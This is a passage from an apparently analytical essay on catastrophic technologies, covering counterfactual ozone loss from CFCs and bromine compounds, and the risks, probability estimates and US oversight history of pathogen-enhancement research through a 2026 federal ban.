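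CFC emissions were growing by 9% a year in the early 1970s, before the boycotts and spray-can bans held them back. If nobody had linked CFCs to ozone loss before the hole appeared, and that growth had continued, emissions would have been about 2.6 times as high in 1985 as in 1974 (1.09¹¹ ≈ 2.6). The hole would have been deeper, and measurements from Halley Bay or the satellite would probably have revealed it sooner. But chemists would have had to explain it without the decade of work on chlorine that followed the 1974 paper, and even with that work they needed about two years. Governments would then have faced a bigger industry, with much more gas already in the air or stored in equipment.

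The ozone hole was partly a piece of luck, because it gave an unmistakable sign of danger over a continent where almost nobody lives, while ozone losses elsewhere were still small. Without the polar clouds, there would have been less damage, but negotiators would have seen nothing nearly so dramatic. For years, people could easily have mistaken the slow global loss that the models predicted for natural variation.

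Skill is easier to see in how governments responded. They signed a treaty with binding limits on CFCs two years after the Halley Bay paper, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone loss, and then tightened it repeatedly. But conditions were favourable. Developing countries accounted for less than 5% of CFC use in the mid-1970s, so a fairly small group of rich countries could deal with most of the problem. The substitutes were cheap enough that, according to Willi and colleagues, few consumers noticed the change.

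This history gives considerable support to the weak form of the uniqueness claim, which is that ordinary science and regulation will catch dangers in time. Researchers found the problem without any special programme to look for dangerous inventions, and ordinary diplomacy dealt with it. But after the first warning only a few countries acted, and only partially, and most governments did not limit CFCs until after the ozone hole was discovered. That was early enough because the chlorine compounds in use did their worst damage over Antarctica first and took decades to build up elsewhere, which neither the chemists nor the diplomats could control.

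## How bad ozone loss could have become

CFCs did not cause a global catastrophe, so judging whether they could have means considering what might have happened instead. Governments might have left them unregulated. Companies might have built the same industry on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Or people might have adopted CFCs decades earlier, before anyone had the science to understand the damage. The 10% threshold is about deaths, but researchers know much more about what would have happened to the ozone in these scenarios than about how many people would have died.

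### A world without controls

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody ever limited ozone-depleting gases. Scientists in the 1980s had predicted huge ozone losses, but governments acted before they could happen. The team wanted to know whether a modern model would also predict those losses.

In the simulation, production of the main CFCs and several related gases, including one halon, grows by 3% a year from 1974, reaching nearly fifteen times the 1974 level by 2065. This rate is cautious, because CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. The model calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together because ozone loss cools the stratosphere, which changes both the winds and the chemistry. An earlier simulation by Prather and colleagues (1996) did not include these interactions. With growth of 5–7%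 a year, it reached a worldwide ozone loss of 10% by 1999, and they stopped it there because they did not trust its results beyond that point.

The losses in this table are relative to 1980. The UV index is the scale weather services use for sunburn risk, and 11 or more counts as extreme.

| Simulated year | State of the ozone layer and sunlight |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of its ozone, and a hole opens over the Arctic in spring |
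| Just before 2040 | The world average falls below 220 Dobson units, the usual cut-off for the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 2040 | The UV index at noon in midsummer approaches 15 in the northern middle latitudes |
| 2052–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone, and the midsummer UV index passes 30 |

The strangest result is the collapse of ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics. Ozone there declines only slowly until about 2050, but the air rises increasingly fast, which cools it. When the temperature falls below about −73 °C, the surface reactions that free chlorine over Antarctica begin on sulphate droplets over the equator. As the chlorine destroys ozone, the air absorbs less sunlight, so it cools further and the reactions speed up.

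By 2065, a fair-skinned person outdoors at noon in a northern midsummer would start to burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15. DNA-damaging radiation would be about 550% stronger than in 1980.

A simpler model gives similar losses after 2000 and also produces the tropical collapse, but the same team ran both models. The later figures are probably somewhat too high for the assumed production. Newman and colleagues note that faster circulation would carry CFCs up to where sunlight destroys them sooner, but the simulation sets their concentrations in advance without allowing for this. Their model also leaves out chemistry in the lower atmosphere and the extra warming of the oceans.

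*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) added the effect on plants. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, which then take less carbon dioxide out of the air. By the end of this century, the air would have held an extra 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly a quarter to a half of today's level. That alone might have added 0.5–1.0 °C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 °C, and most of the rest would have come from CFCs, which are themselves greenhouse gases. According to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, this study also assumed that CFC use would grow by 3% a year.

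### Whether people would have kept emitting

Both simulations assume that people would have kept making more of these gases for many decades while the damage became obvious, which is doubtful.

Even without the warning of 1974, measurements would have revealed the ozone hole by the mid-1980s or soon after. Production could have kept growing until 2065 only if scientists had failed to explain the hole for eighty years, or if governments had ignored the explanation while a second hole opened over the Arctic and ordinary summers became dangerous in Europe, China and the United States. The substitutes were also cheap. Paul Young, who led the study of plants, does not treat his scenario as a forecast either. *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, in Advanced Science News, quotes him as hoping that "we never would have reached the catastrophic world as we simulated".

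A long delay is easier to imagine than permanent inaction. In *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), Crutzen describes what happened as "a close call". He thinks that if the British team had given up its measurements in Antarctica, governments might have felt far less urgency, and a hole could also have developed at high northern latitudes. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, the northern hole does not form until about 2020.

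If the world had followed the simulation and then stopped all emissions in 2020, a generation late, ozone loss would have kept growing for a while because the gas takes about four to six years to reach the upper stratosphere. Ozone falls roughly in line with the amount of chlorine and bromine, which suggests a peak loss of about a fifth worldwide. Based on the lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, between 56% and 75% of the excess gas would still have been in the air in 2050, even without further leaks from old refrigerators and foam.

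Assuming 3% growth affects the dates more than the chemistry. At about 7% growth, chlorine would have reached 9 parts per billion around 2002, instead of about 2019 at 3%. Faster growth would have left less time to respond but made the damage obvious sooner.

### From ozone loss to deaths

Neither simulation estimates deaths. To cross the 10% threshold, ozone loss would have to kill more than 80 million people a year for a decade, more than now die each year from all causes.

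Skin cancer from ozone loss could not have come close to causing a global catastrophe. It usually takes decades to develop, and most patients survive it. The National Academy of Sciences' 1975 study of nuclear war projected that even severe ozone loss lasting for years would raise skin cancer by no more than 30%. A smaller loss that lasted for generations might cause more cancer in total, but the deaths would be spread over a much longer time. People can also reduce their exposure to ultraviolet light by covering up, staying indoors at noon and wearing sunglasses.

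Crops, livestock and plankton have no such options, so a catastrophe would have to come through the food supply. Calculations by Young and colleagues imply that plants in general would grow less. But they estimate carbon storage, and reduced storage in forests is poor evidence about wheat or rice, which farmers can breed for tolerance or replace with hardier crops. An extra 2.5 °C of warming by 2100 would also reduce many harvests, though again over decades.

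If the world lost about a fifth of its ozone, deaths on a globally catastrophic scale seem unlikely. They are much harder to rule out if it lost two-thirds, because no farmer has ever grown food under a UV index of 30. The collapse of tropical ozone would add to the danger, since it would take only six years and come on top of losses already under way at every latitude. But ozone loss would reach that point only after people had ignored severe damage elsewhere for decades.

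CFCs are therefore a weaker counterexample to the uniqueness of nuclear weapons than the ozone figures suggest. There is good evidence that they could have destroyed most of the ozone layer, but they could have killed a tenth of humanity within a decade only if food production had suffered badly enough, which is uncertain, and if people had kept emitting them for an implausibly long time.

### If the industry had used bromine

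People might have had much less time to respond to ozone loss if chemical companies had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) wrote that the world would then have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s" (as printed in Crutzen and Brauch), probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem or had the instruments to measure it. Nobody had worried about releasing chlorine or bromine before 1974, and he concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky".

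Bromine is more destructive because it spends more of its time in forms that attack ozone. Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere stays in harmless compounds until cold clouds release it. The corresponding bromine compounds come apart easily in sunlight, without any clouds, and bromine atoms rarely form new ones by reacting with methane, as chlorine atoms do. Bromine also works together with chlorine:

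- Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂

This cycle turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules and releases both atoms to start again. Like the Antarctic chlorine cycle, it needs no free oxygen atoms, so it can run in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is.

Published estimates of how much more ozone bromine destroys than chlorine, atom for atom, differ mainly because they describe different places. Crutzen and Brauch give a factor of almost 100. Yang, Abraham and colleagues (2014), in *How sensitive is the recovery of stratospheric ozone*, cite about 100 for the lower stratosphere at high latitudes but about 65 as a global annual average. Newman and colleagues use 60 and warn that the factor would change if there were much more chlorine.

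Yang and colleagues used a climate model to measure how bromine's effect on ozone depends on chlorine. They ran it with two levels of chlorine and three of bromine, then repeated each run with an extra 5 parts per trillion of bromine. At high latitudes, the extra bromine destroyed 30–40% more ozone when chlorine was near its present level than when it was near its natural level. An industry that used bromine instead of chlorine would have left much less chlorine for bromine to react with, so multiplying the damage from CFCs by 60 or 100 would probably overstate the ozone loss.

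Even so, Crutzen's date in the 1970s is not absurd. Each molecule of CFC-11 contains three chlorine atoms, and northern air held about 70 parts per trillion of the gas in 1971. If those atoms had been bromine, a factor of 60 would make them equivalent to about 12.6 parts per billion of chlorine, slightly more than the 11.5 in the unregulated simulation for 2020. But much of that gas had yet to reach the stratosphere, and the factor may not hold so far outside the range that scientists have tested. This calculation only checks whether the date is plausible and can't replace a model. Newman and colleagues simulated mostly chlorine compounds, and Yang and colleagues added only a trace of bromine, so neither group simulated the industry that Crutzen imagined.

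### Whether chlorine was an arbitrary choice

Manufacturers had practical reasons for choosing chlorine, though people sometimes retell Crutzen's remark as if they had picked it by chance. CFC-12 boils at about −30 °C, which suits refrigerators and spray cans. Replacing both of its chlorine atoms with bromine produces a liquid that boils at around room temperature and would barely work as a propellant. Replacing the chlorine in CFC-11 with bromine raises the boiling point from about 24 °C to more than 100 °C.

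Compounds with a single bromine atom can boil at much lower temperatures, so chemistry did not rule out a bromine refrigerant. Cost was a bigger obstacle. Seawater contains roughly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, and manufacturers can make chlorine cheaply and in bulk from ordinary salt, so they would have needed a good reason to pay for bromine in a mass-market product.

Companies sold halons for fire extinguishers despite their price. Halons put out flames largely because their bromine comes loose in the heat and interrupts the chain reactions that keep a fire burning. The market for them was much smaller than the one for CFCs, but large enough to matter for the ozone layer. Yang and colleagues give the stratosphere's total bromine in 2008 as 22.5 parts per trillion, when there was more than a hundred times as much chlorine. If bromine is 60 times as effective as chlorine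 at destroying ozone, atom for atom, that bromine had the same effect as 1.35 parts per billion of chlorine, or nearly half the effect of the chlorine itself. Halons were not the only source of the bromine, since some came from natural sources, including algae.

Bromine compounds tend to break up more easily than CFCs, and many would decompose before they rose high enough to do much harm. Halons last from a few years to several decades, depending on the compound. An industry that relied on the less stable compounds would have done less damage, and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner once production stopped.

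Crutzen's argument does not depend on industry's choice of chlorine over bromine having been arbitrary. He offers a second version, in which industry makes the same CFCs but chlorine behaves more like bromine. Chlorine's actual behavior is a lucky fact of nature, like the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, and nobody deserves credit for it. The scarcity of bromine is another such fact.

The bromine case is the most worrying of these histories for human survival, mainly because ozone loss would have been so fast. Ozone stations set up in the 1950s would have recorded the losses, but governments could not have banned the right product until somebody identified it. Chemists in 1971 were arguing about nitrogen oxides, and might well have blamed aircraft or nuclear tests first. Several years of severe ozone loss over farmland everywhere could have caused a famine, but nobody can say how far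 harvests would have fallen or whether a tenth of humanity would have died. Because nobody adopted the bromine technology for refrigerators or spray cans, the case shows only that a harmless-looking chemical industry might have had catastrophic potential, not that the real one did.

### If CFCs had come before the science

In the remaining alternative history, industry adopts the same chemicals, CFCs, but around 1800. People discussed this scenario informally online in 2023. One rough estimate scaled up the real losses to 150 years of use, without modeling the atmosphere. It put the ozone loss at about 90% over the poles and temperate regions and 50% over the tropics, with the victims having no idea why.

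People in 1800 could not have made CFCs. Nobody isolated fluorine until 1886, and the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts made the first CFCs in the 1890s. Even then, refrigerators that used them would have had few buyers, because hardly any homes had the electricity to run one.

It is fairer to suppose that the CFC industry began in the mid-1890s, about 35 years before it did. If the rest of its history had shifted earlier by the same amount, the Antarctic hole would have been obvious by about 1950, before the British station at Halley Bay existed. The station's first readings would already have been low, and with no earlier record for comparison, Dobson might have attributed the whole pattern to the polar winds. If Rowland and Molina had still published their explanation in 1974, the atmosphere by then would have resembled that of 2009 in the unregulated simulation, with roughly a tenth of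 the world's ozone lost.

This probably exaggerates the danger, because the world economy of 1910 could not have bought nearly as much CFC as that of 1945. Falling ozone would also have given chemists a reason to study the stratosphere before 1974. The industrial growth that created a mass market for refrigerators also paid for the laboratories and instruments that scientists used to discover the harm. That link is weak, however, because the first warning came more than forty years after Midgley's refrigerant, and Lovelock built his detector for other purposes.

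If CFCs had entered use in the 1890s, much more ozone would have been lost, but the evidence on skin cancer and food suggests that the loss would still have been unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. For two-thirds of the ozone to have been lost before the 1974 warning, CFCs would have had to enter use in the late 1830s, nearly fifty years before anyone isolated the fluorine needed to make them.

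## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Pathogen enhancement is research expected to make a disease agent spread more easily or cause worse disease. Many people call it gain-of-function research, although strictly that term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes threaten nobody. The possible danger of a deadlier or more contagious germ is easy to foresee, whereas CFCs were on sale for more than forty years before anyone suspected them of causing harm. Scientists on both sides of the debate accept that an accident could in principle start a pandemic. They disagree about how likely that is, how many people would die, and whether scientists could learn the same things from safer research.

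### Weapons programmes and the treaty against them

Governments have made pathogens more dangerous on purpose. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) counts seven national biological weapons programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. It also lists 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which a state used or may have used such weapons. These attacks were small compared with a global catastrophe. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of about 330 casualties each, and the worst outbreak that followed one of them killed an estimated 30,000 people.

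The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly broke it, with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, its scientists developed agents that were deadlier than natural ones and harder to diagnose or treat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

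The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When factories in China broke the rules on CFC-11, scientists in other countries could detect the gas in the air within a few years, but a biological weapons laboratory that works as intended releases nothing for them to measure.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. That is unsurprising, since a highly contagious weapon would probably spread back to the country that used it. But they worry that a government might one day want such a weapon as a deterrent.

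### What has escaped

In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to infect people again, first in China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, although a virus circulating naturally should have changed a good deal by then. Most researchers therefore think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though nobody has shown which. It was fairly mild, partly because many older people were already immune, and its descendants circulated until 2009. Nobody had enhanced this virus, but the outbreak is the best evidence that a mistake in research or vaccine work can spread a disease to every continent.

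Two years later, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the cause remained in dispute for more than a decade. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the official explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site. The release could not have caused a global catastrophe, because anthrax rarely passes from person to person.

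Some escapes did involve contagious diseases. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed a medical photographer who worked in the building. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004, among more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Few people died in these incidents. Health officials contained the SARS outbreaks by tracing and isolating contacts. This is much harder with influenza because people can spread it before they feel ill.

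### Mousepox and bird flu

Australian researchers trying to control wild mice by making them infertile reported in 2001 that they had accidentally made a virus deadlier. Their altered mousepox virus killed mice, including some that they had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result alarmed specialists in biological weapons. This is the closest pathogen research has come to the hidden danger of CFCs, since competent scientists with a harmless aim produced something they had not expected. Unlike Midgley's chemists, they discovered the danger within weeks, because the mice died during the experiment.

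In the better-known dispute, researchers deliberately tried to make H5N1 bird flu more contagious. People occasionally caught the virus from poultry, and it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had achieved a similar result by a different method. The US government paid for the work.

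*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, reviewed the manuscripts. The board advised against publishing them as written. Its members worried that any reader could misuse the papers, and that nobody could withdraw the details afterwards. Supporters of publication replied that health agencies needed the results to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and that details shared with hundreds of laboratories wouldn't stay secret. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his final paper to an American journal. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

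Szilard faced a similar choice when he tried to persuade physicists to keep their work on fission secret, but he acted before they had done most of the experiments. By the time the biosecurity board saw the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results to an audience of virologists.

### The case for the research

Influenza viruses change all the time, whether or not anyone studies them. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes a virologist who says people can wait for a new threat and then fight it, or "preemptively build our arsenals". Because vaccines take months to make, an early start matters. If experiments can show which changes would let an animal virus spread among people, health agencies can look for those changes in samples from farms and start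 preparing a vaccine before the first human outbreak. Defenders of the research say officials already use such findings when they decide which vaccine strains to prepare and stockpile. They also hope for drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, argued in 2012 that the benefits of this research outweighed the risks. But Infection Control Today reported that he also thought scientists had not done enough to make that case to the public.

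Critics doubt that the benefits are as large as this suggests. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, wrote in Scientific American in 2015 that methods of predicting pandemic risk had "never succeeded in identifying a strain as risky before a pandemic occurred". The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, so a finding about one strain may not hold for another. The microbiologists Casadevall and Shenk took a middle position in 2012. They asked for a clearer scientific reason for the experiments and suggested that researchers could develop safer systems that provide comparable information.

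Lipsitch makes a good point about prediction, but the research can be useful in other ways. If a laboratory finds a worrying feature in a virus from a sick cow, the research helps it judge how urgently to act. Nobody has produced an example of a pandemic that this research prevented, though one would be hard to recognise because the outbreak would not have happened.

### Two estimates millions of times apart

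In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on health security, estimated that this kind of research had a 0.01–0.1% chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic, which they thought would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that compares the two estimates, notes that they started from the same data. The 2014 estimate is equivalent to one pandemic per laboratory every 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the two differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million.

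Both sides multiply the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that this infection starts a pandemic. For the first number, Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"* (2015), they preferred records from the government's own infectious disease laboratories, which had 3 known infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per worker for every 2,000 hours, or roughly one year of full-time work. From these data, they estimated a pandemic risk of 0.05–0.6% per worker per year, which implies that between 5% and 60% of infected workers would start a pandemic.

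Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, argued that these averages did not apply to his laboratory. His staff had long training, handled animals in pairs, wore protective equipment and worked with the virus only inside sealed cabinets. All had been vaccinated against the strain they studied. He lowered his estimate of the risk further for each extra precaution.

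If seven precautions each cut the risk to a tenth and work independently, together they cut it by a factor of 10 million, about the size of the gap between the two estimates. But precautions often fail together. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues had wrongly believed the samples were dead. The staff had not used high-containment equipment because they thought they didn't need it.

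The two sides also disagree about what the absence of viral infections shows. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories told the CDC of 639 possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of them infected a worker, but nobody died and nobody passed the infection on. None of the infections was viral, which seems to favour Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the risk could still be sizeable. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* years of observation, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 2,000 laboratory-years without a viral infection, the rate could be as high as 0.15% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that accidental infections have happened at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that most countries under-report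 them.

The estimates differ partly because Fouchier described one unusually careful laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby described a typical one. A government deciding whether to allow a line of research has to consider all the laboratories that might take it up, including the careless ones. By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. If each has a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per year, the chance that at least one does so within 20 years is between 3% and 24%.

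Fouchier's laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but his figure can't be a realistic estimate of the risk. If there was even a one-in-a-million chance that he had overlooked some way for the virus to get out, that possibility would matter far more than the risks he calculated. The physicists who underestimated Castle Bravo were also experts in their own field. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation is weakest at its second step, which assumes that a virus altered to spread among laboratory animals would spread well among people. Nobody knows whether that is true, so their upper figures are probably too high.

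### From a pandemic to a tenth of humanity

Most pandemics are not global catastrophes. Even the influenza of 1918 fell short of the 10% threshold, and Covid-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population. A disease that infected a third of the world would have to kill about 30% of those infected to reach the threshold. Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case is 1.4 billion deaths, which would happen if a third of the 7 billion people then alive caught a virus as deadly as H5N1 seemed to be.

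The 60% death rate for H5N1 bird flu leaves out people with mild infections who never saw a doctor, so a contagious version may be less deadly than that figure suggests. A virus may also become less lethal as it becomes more contagious, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that evolution often works against diseases that are both very deadly and very contagious. But they point out that each of the worst properties already occurs in some natural disease, though no known disease has them all, and that biotechnology might one day make it possible to combine them.

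Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in several ways. One starts from a study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002–0.1% a year. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk, so they doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research takes place outside the United States.

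| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | Accidents in his own laboratory | Once in 33 billion years |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Accidents in one typical laboratory | 0.01–0.1% a year |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in all such American research | 0.002–0.1% a year |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016–0.8% a year |

If the last estimate held for a century, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1.6% and 55%. Few of those pandemics would kill a tenth of humanity. Gryphon estimated that an ordinary influenza virus that escaped from a laboratory would kill 4 to 80 million people, far below the 800 million or so needed for a global catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to human extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

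Another of their methods uses past terrorist attacks. Attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, and the chance that a chemical or biological attack kills at least *N* people is roughly *N*^−0.5. With one attack a year, this formula gives about a 1 in 28,000 chance each year of an attack that kills at least 800 million. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since nearly all the recorded attacks killed few people or none. It also assumes that future attackers will be no more capable than past ones.

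*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where the median guess was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.1% a year, more than thirty times what the formula gives. People who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most experts.

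None of these numbers is reliable, but catastrophic potential depends on whether a catastrophe is plausible, not on its exact probability. Enhanced pathogens are a stronger candidate than CFCs because a contagious disease could reach most of the world within months of a single mistake, while ozone loss would have taken decades of continued production to become catastrophic. It is uncertain whether researchers could or would make a pathogen deadly enough. Panofsky called the potential of biological weapons "undemonstrated" in 1998, and it still is. Yet epidemics have killed much larger shares of populations that had no immunity, so the strong form of the uniqueness claim requires more confidence about the limits of biology than anyone can justify.

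Pathogen enhancement isn't a near-miss technology, because people recognised the danger early. Its history is mostly about what governments did once they knew.

### American oversight from 2012 to 2025

Scientists acted before the American government did. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that made H5N1 more contagious, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government published new rules for such work in February 2013, a month after the pause ended.

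The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. Besides the anthrax incident, staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Officials stopped funding selected experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

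In 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The White House published guidance in January, and in December the health department set out how it would decide whether to fund research likely to produce an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The arms-control specialists Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. No other department set up a review system under the guidance.

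Covid-19 turned this specialist dispute into a political one. Scientists and governments disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a research accident. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research-related accident was the likely origin, while its Democratic members said that both explanations remained plausible. Many virologists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Regardless of the virus's origin, there is also disagreement about bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. Some critics say the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules should have covered this research, but NIH decided that they didn't.

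In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that had one category for research whose results could be misused and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy covered more studies than the old rules but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects.

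Laboratories had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying it out. In July, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The replacement was due in early September 2025 and arrived more than ten months late.

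### The 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House science office approved on 20 July 2026, forbids federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules had required a review instead. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

The ban covers research that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven listed outcomes and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more contagious, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms. The policy applies to every biological agent, whereas earlier rules applied largely to listed agents.

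Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project falls under these definitions. If it might, their institution assesses it, and a single independent board then checks that it will not become banned research. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared safe. Scientists who discover partway through a project that they may have produced something dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

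These rules fix some weaknesses. Under the 2017 system, the department that wanted to fund an experiment also reviewed it. The new board reviews projects for every agency, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. The requirement to stop and report also suits surprises like the mousepox result, which no review of the original proposal would have caught.

The main problem is deciding what the policy bans. Its examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs a health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Both fall far short of a global catastrophe. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, yet the prohibition is absolute in the main text. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, told a reporter that the policy might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive",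 according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The earlier pause suggests what effects a broad reading would have. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, who said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would prefer the government to spend money on safer buildings and better training. If the ban mainly stops work on diseases that could never cause a pandemic, it will hold back medical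 knowledge and do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy gives two different deadlines for writing it, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers dated 28 July, uses the earlier deadline and keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review board are in place. NIH is also replacing its general safety guidelines for genetic research, which date from shortly after the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different species. It published a draft in August. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to all biological hazards and promises less paperwork for low-risk work.

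American policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous has been much less steady than the Montreal Protocol, which governments tightened step by step. Since 2014 the US government has announced a pause, a review system, a broader policy that NIH dropped the day after it was due to start, a second pause and a ban. Part of the reason is that scientists could settle arguments about CFCs by measuring ozone and chlorine, but nobody can measure how close a laboratory has come to starting a pandemic.

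The ban also covers only federally funded research. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities and other institutions that receive federal life-science money must now report their privately funded work in this area, but companies that take no federal money have only been "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law from Congress, and such a law would still not cover foreign laboratories that work without American money.

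## Mirror life: a hazard identified before the technology exists

The 2026 American ban on high-risk research includes mirror organisms in a footnote, although nobody has made one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, suggests that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Unlike with CFCs, scientists have described the feared harm and asked everyone to stop before there is an organism to study.

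### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

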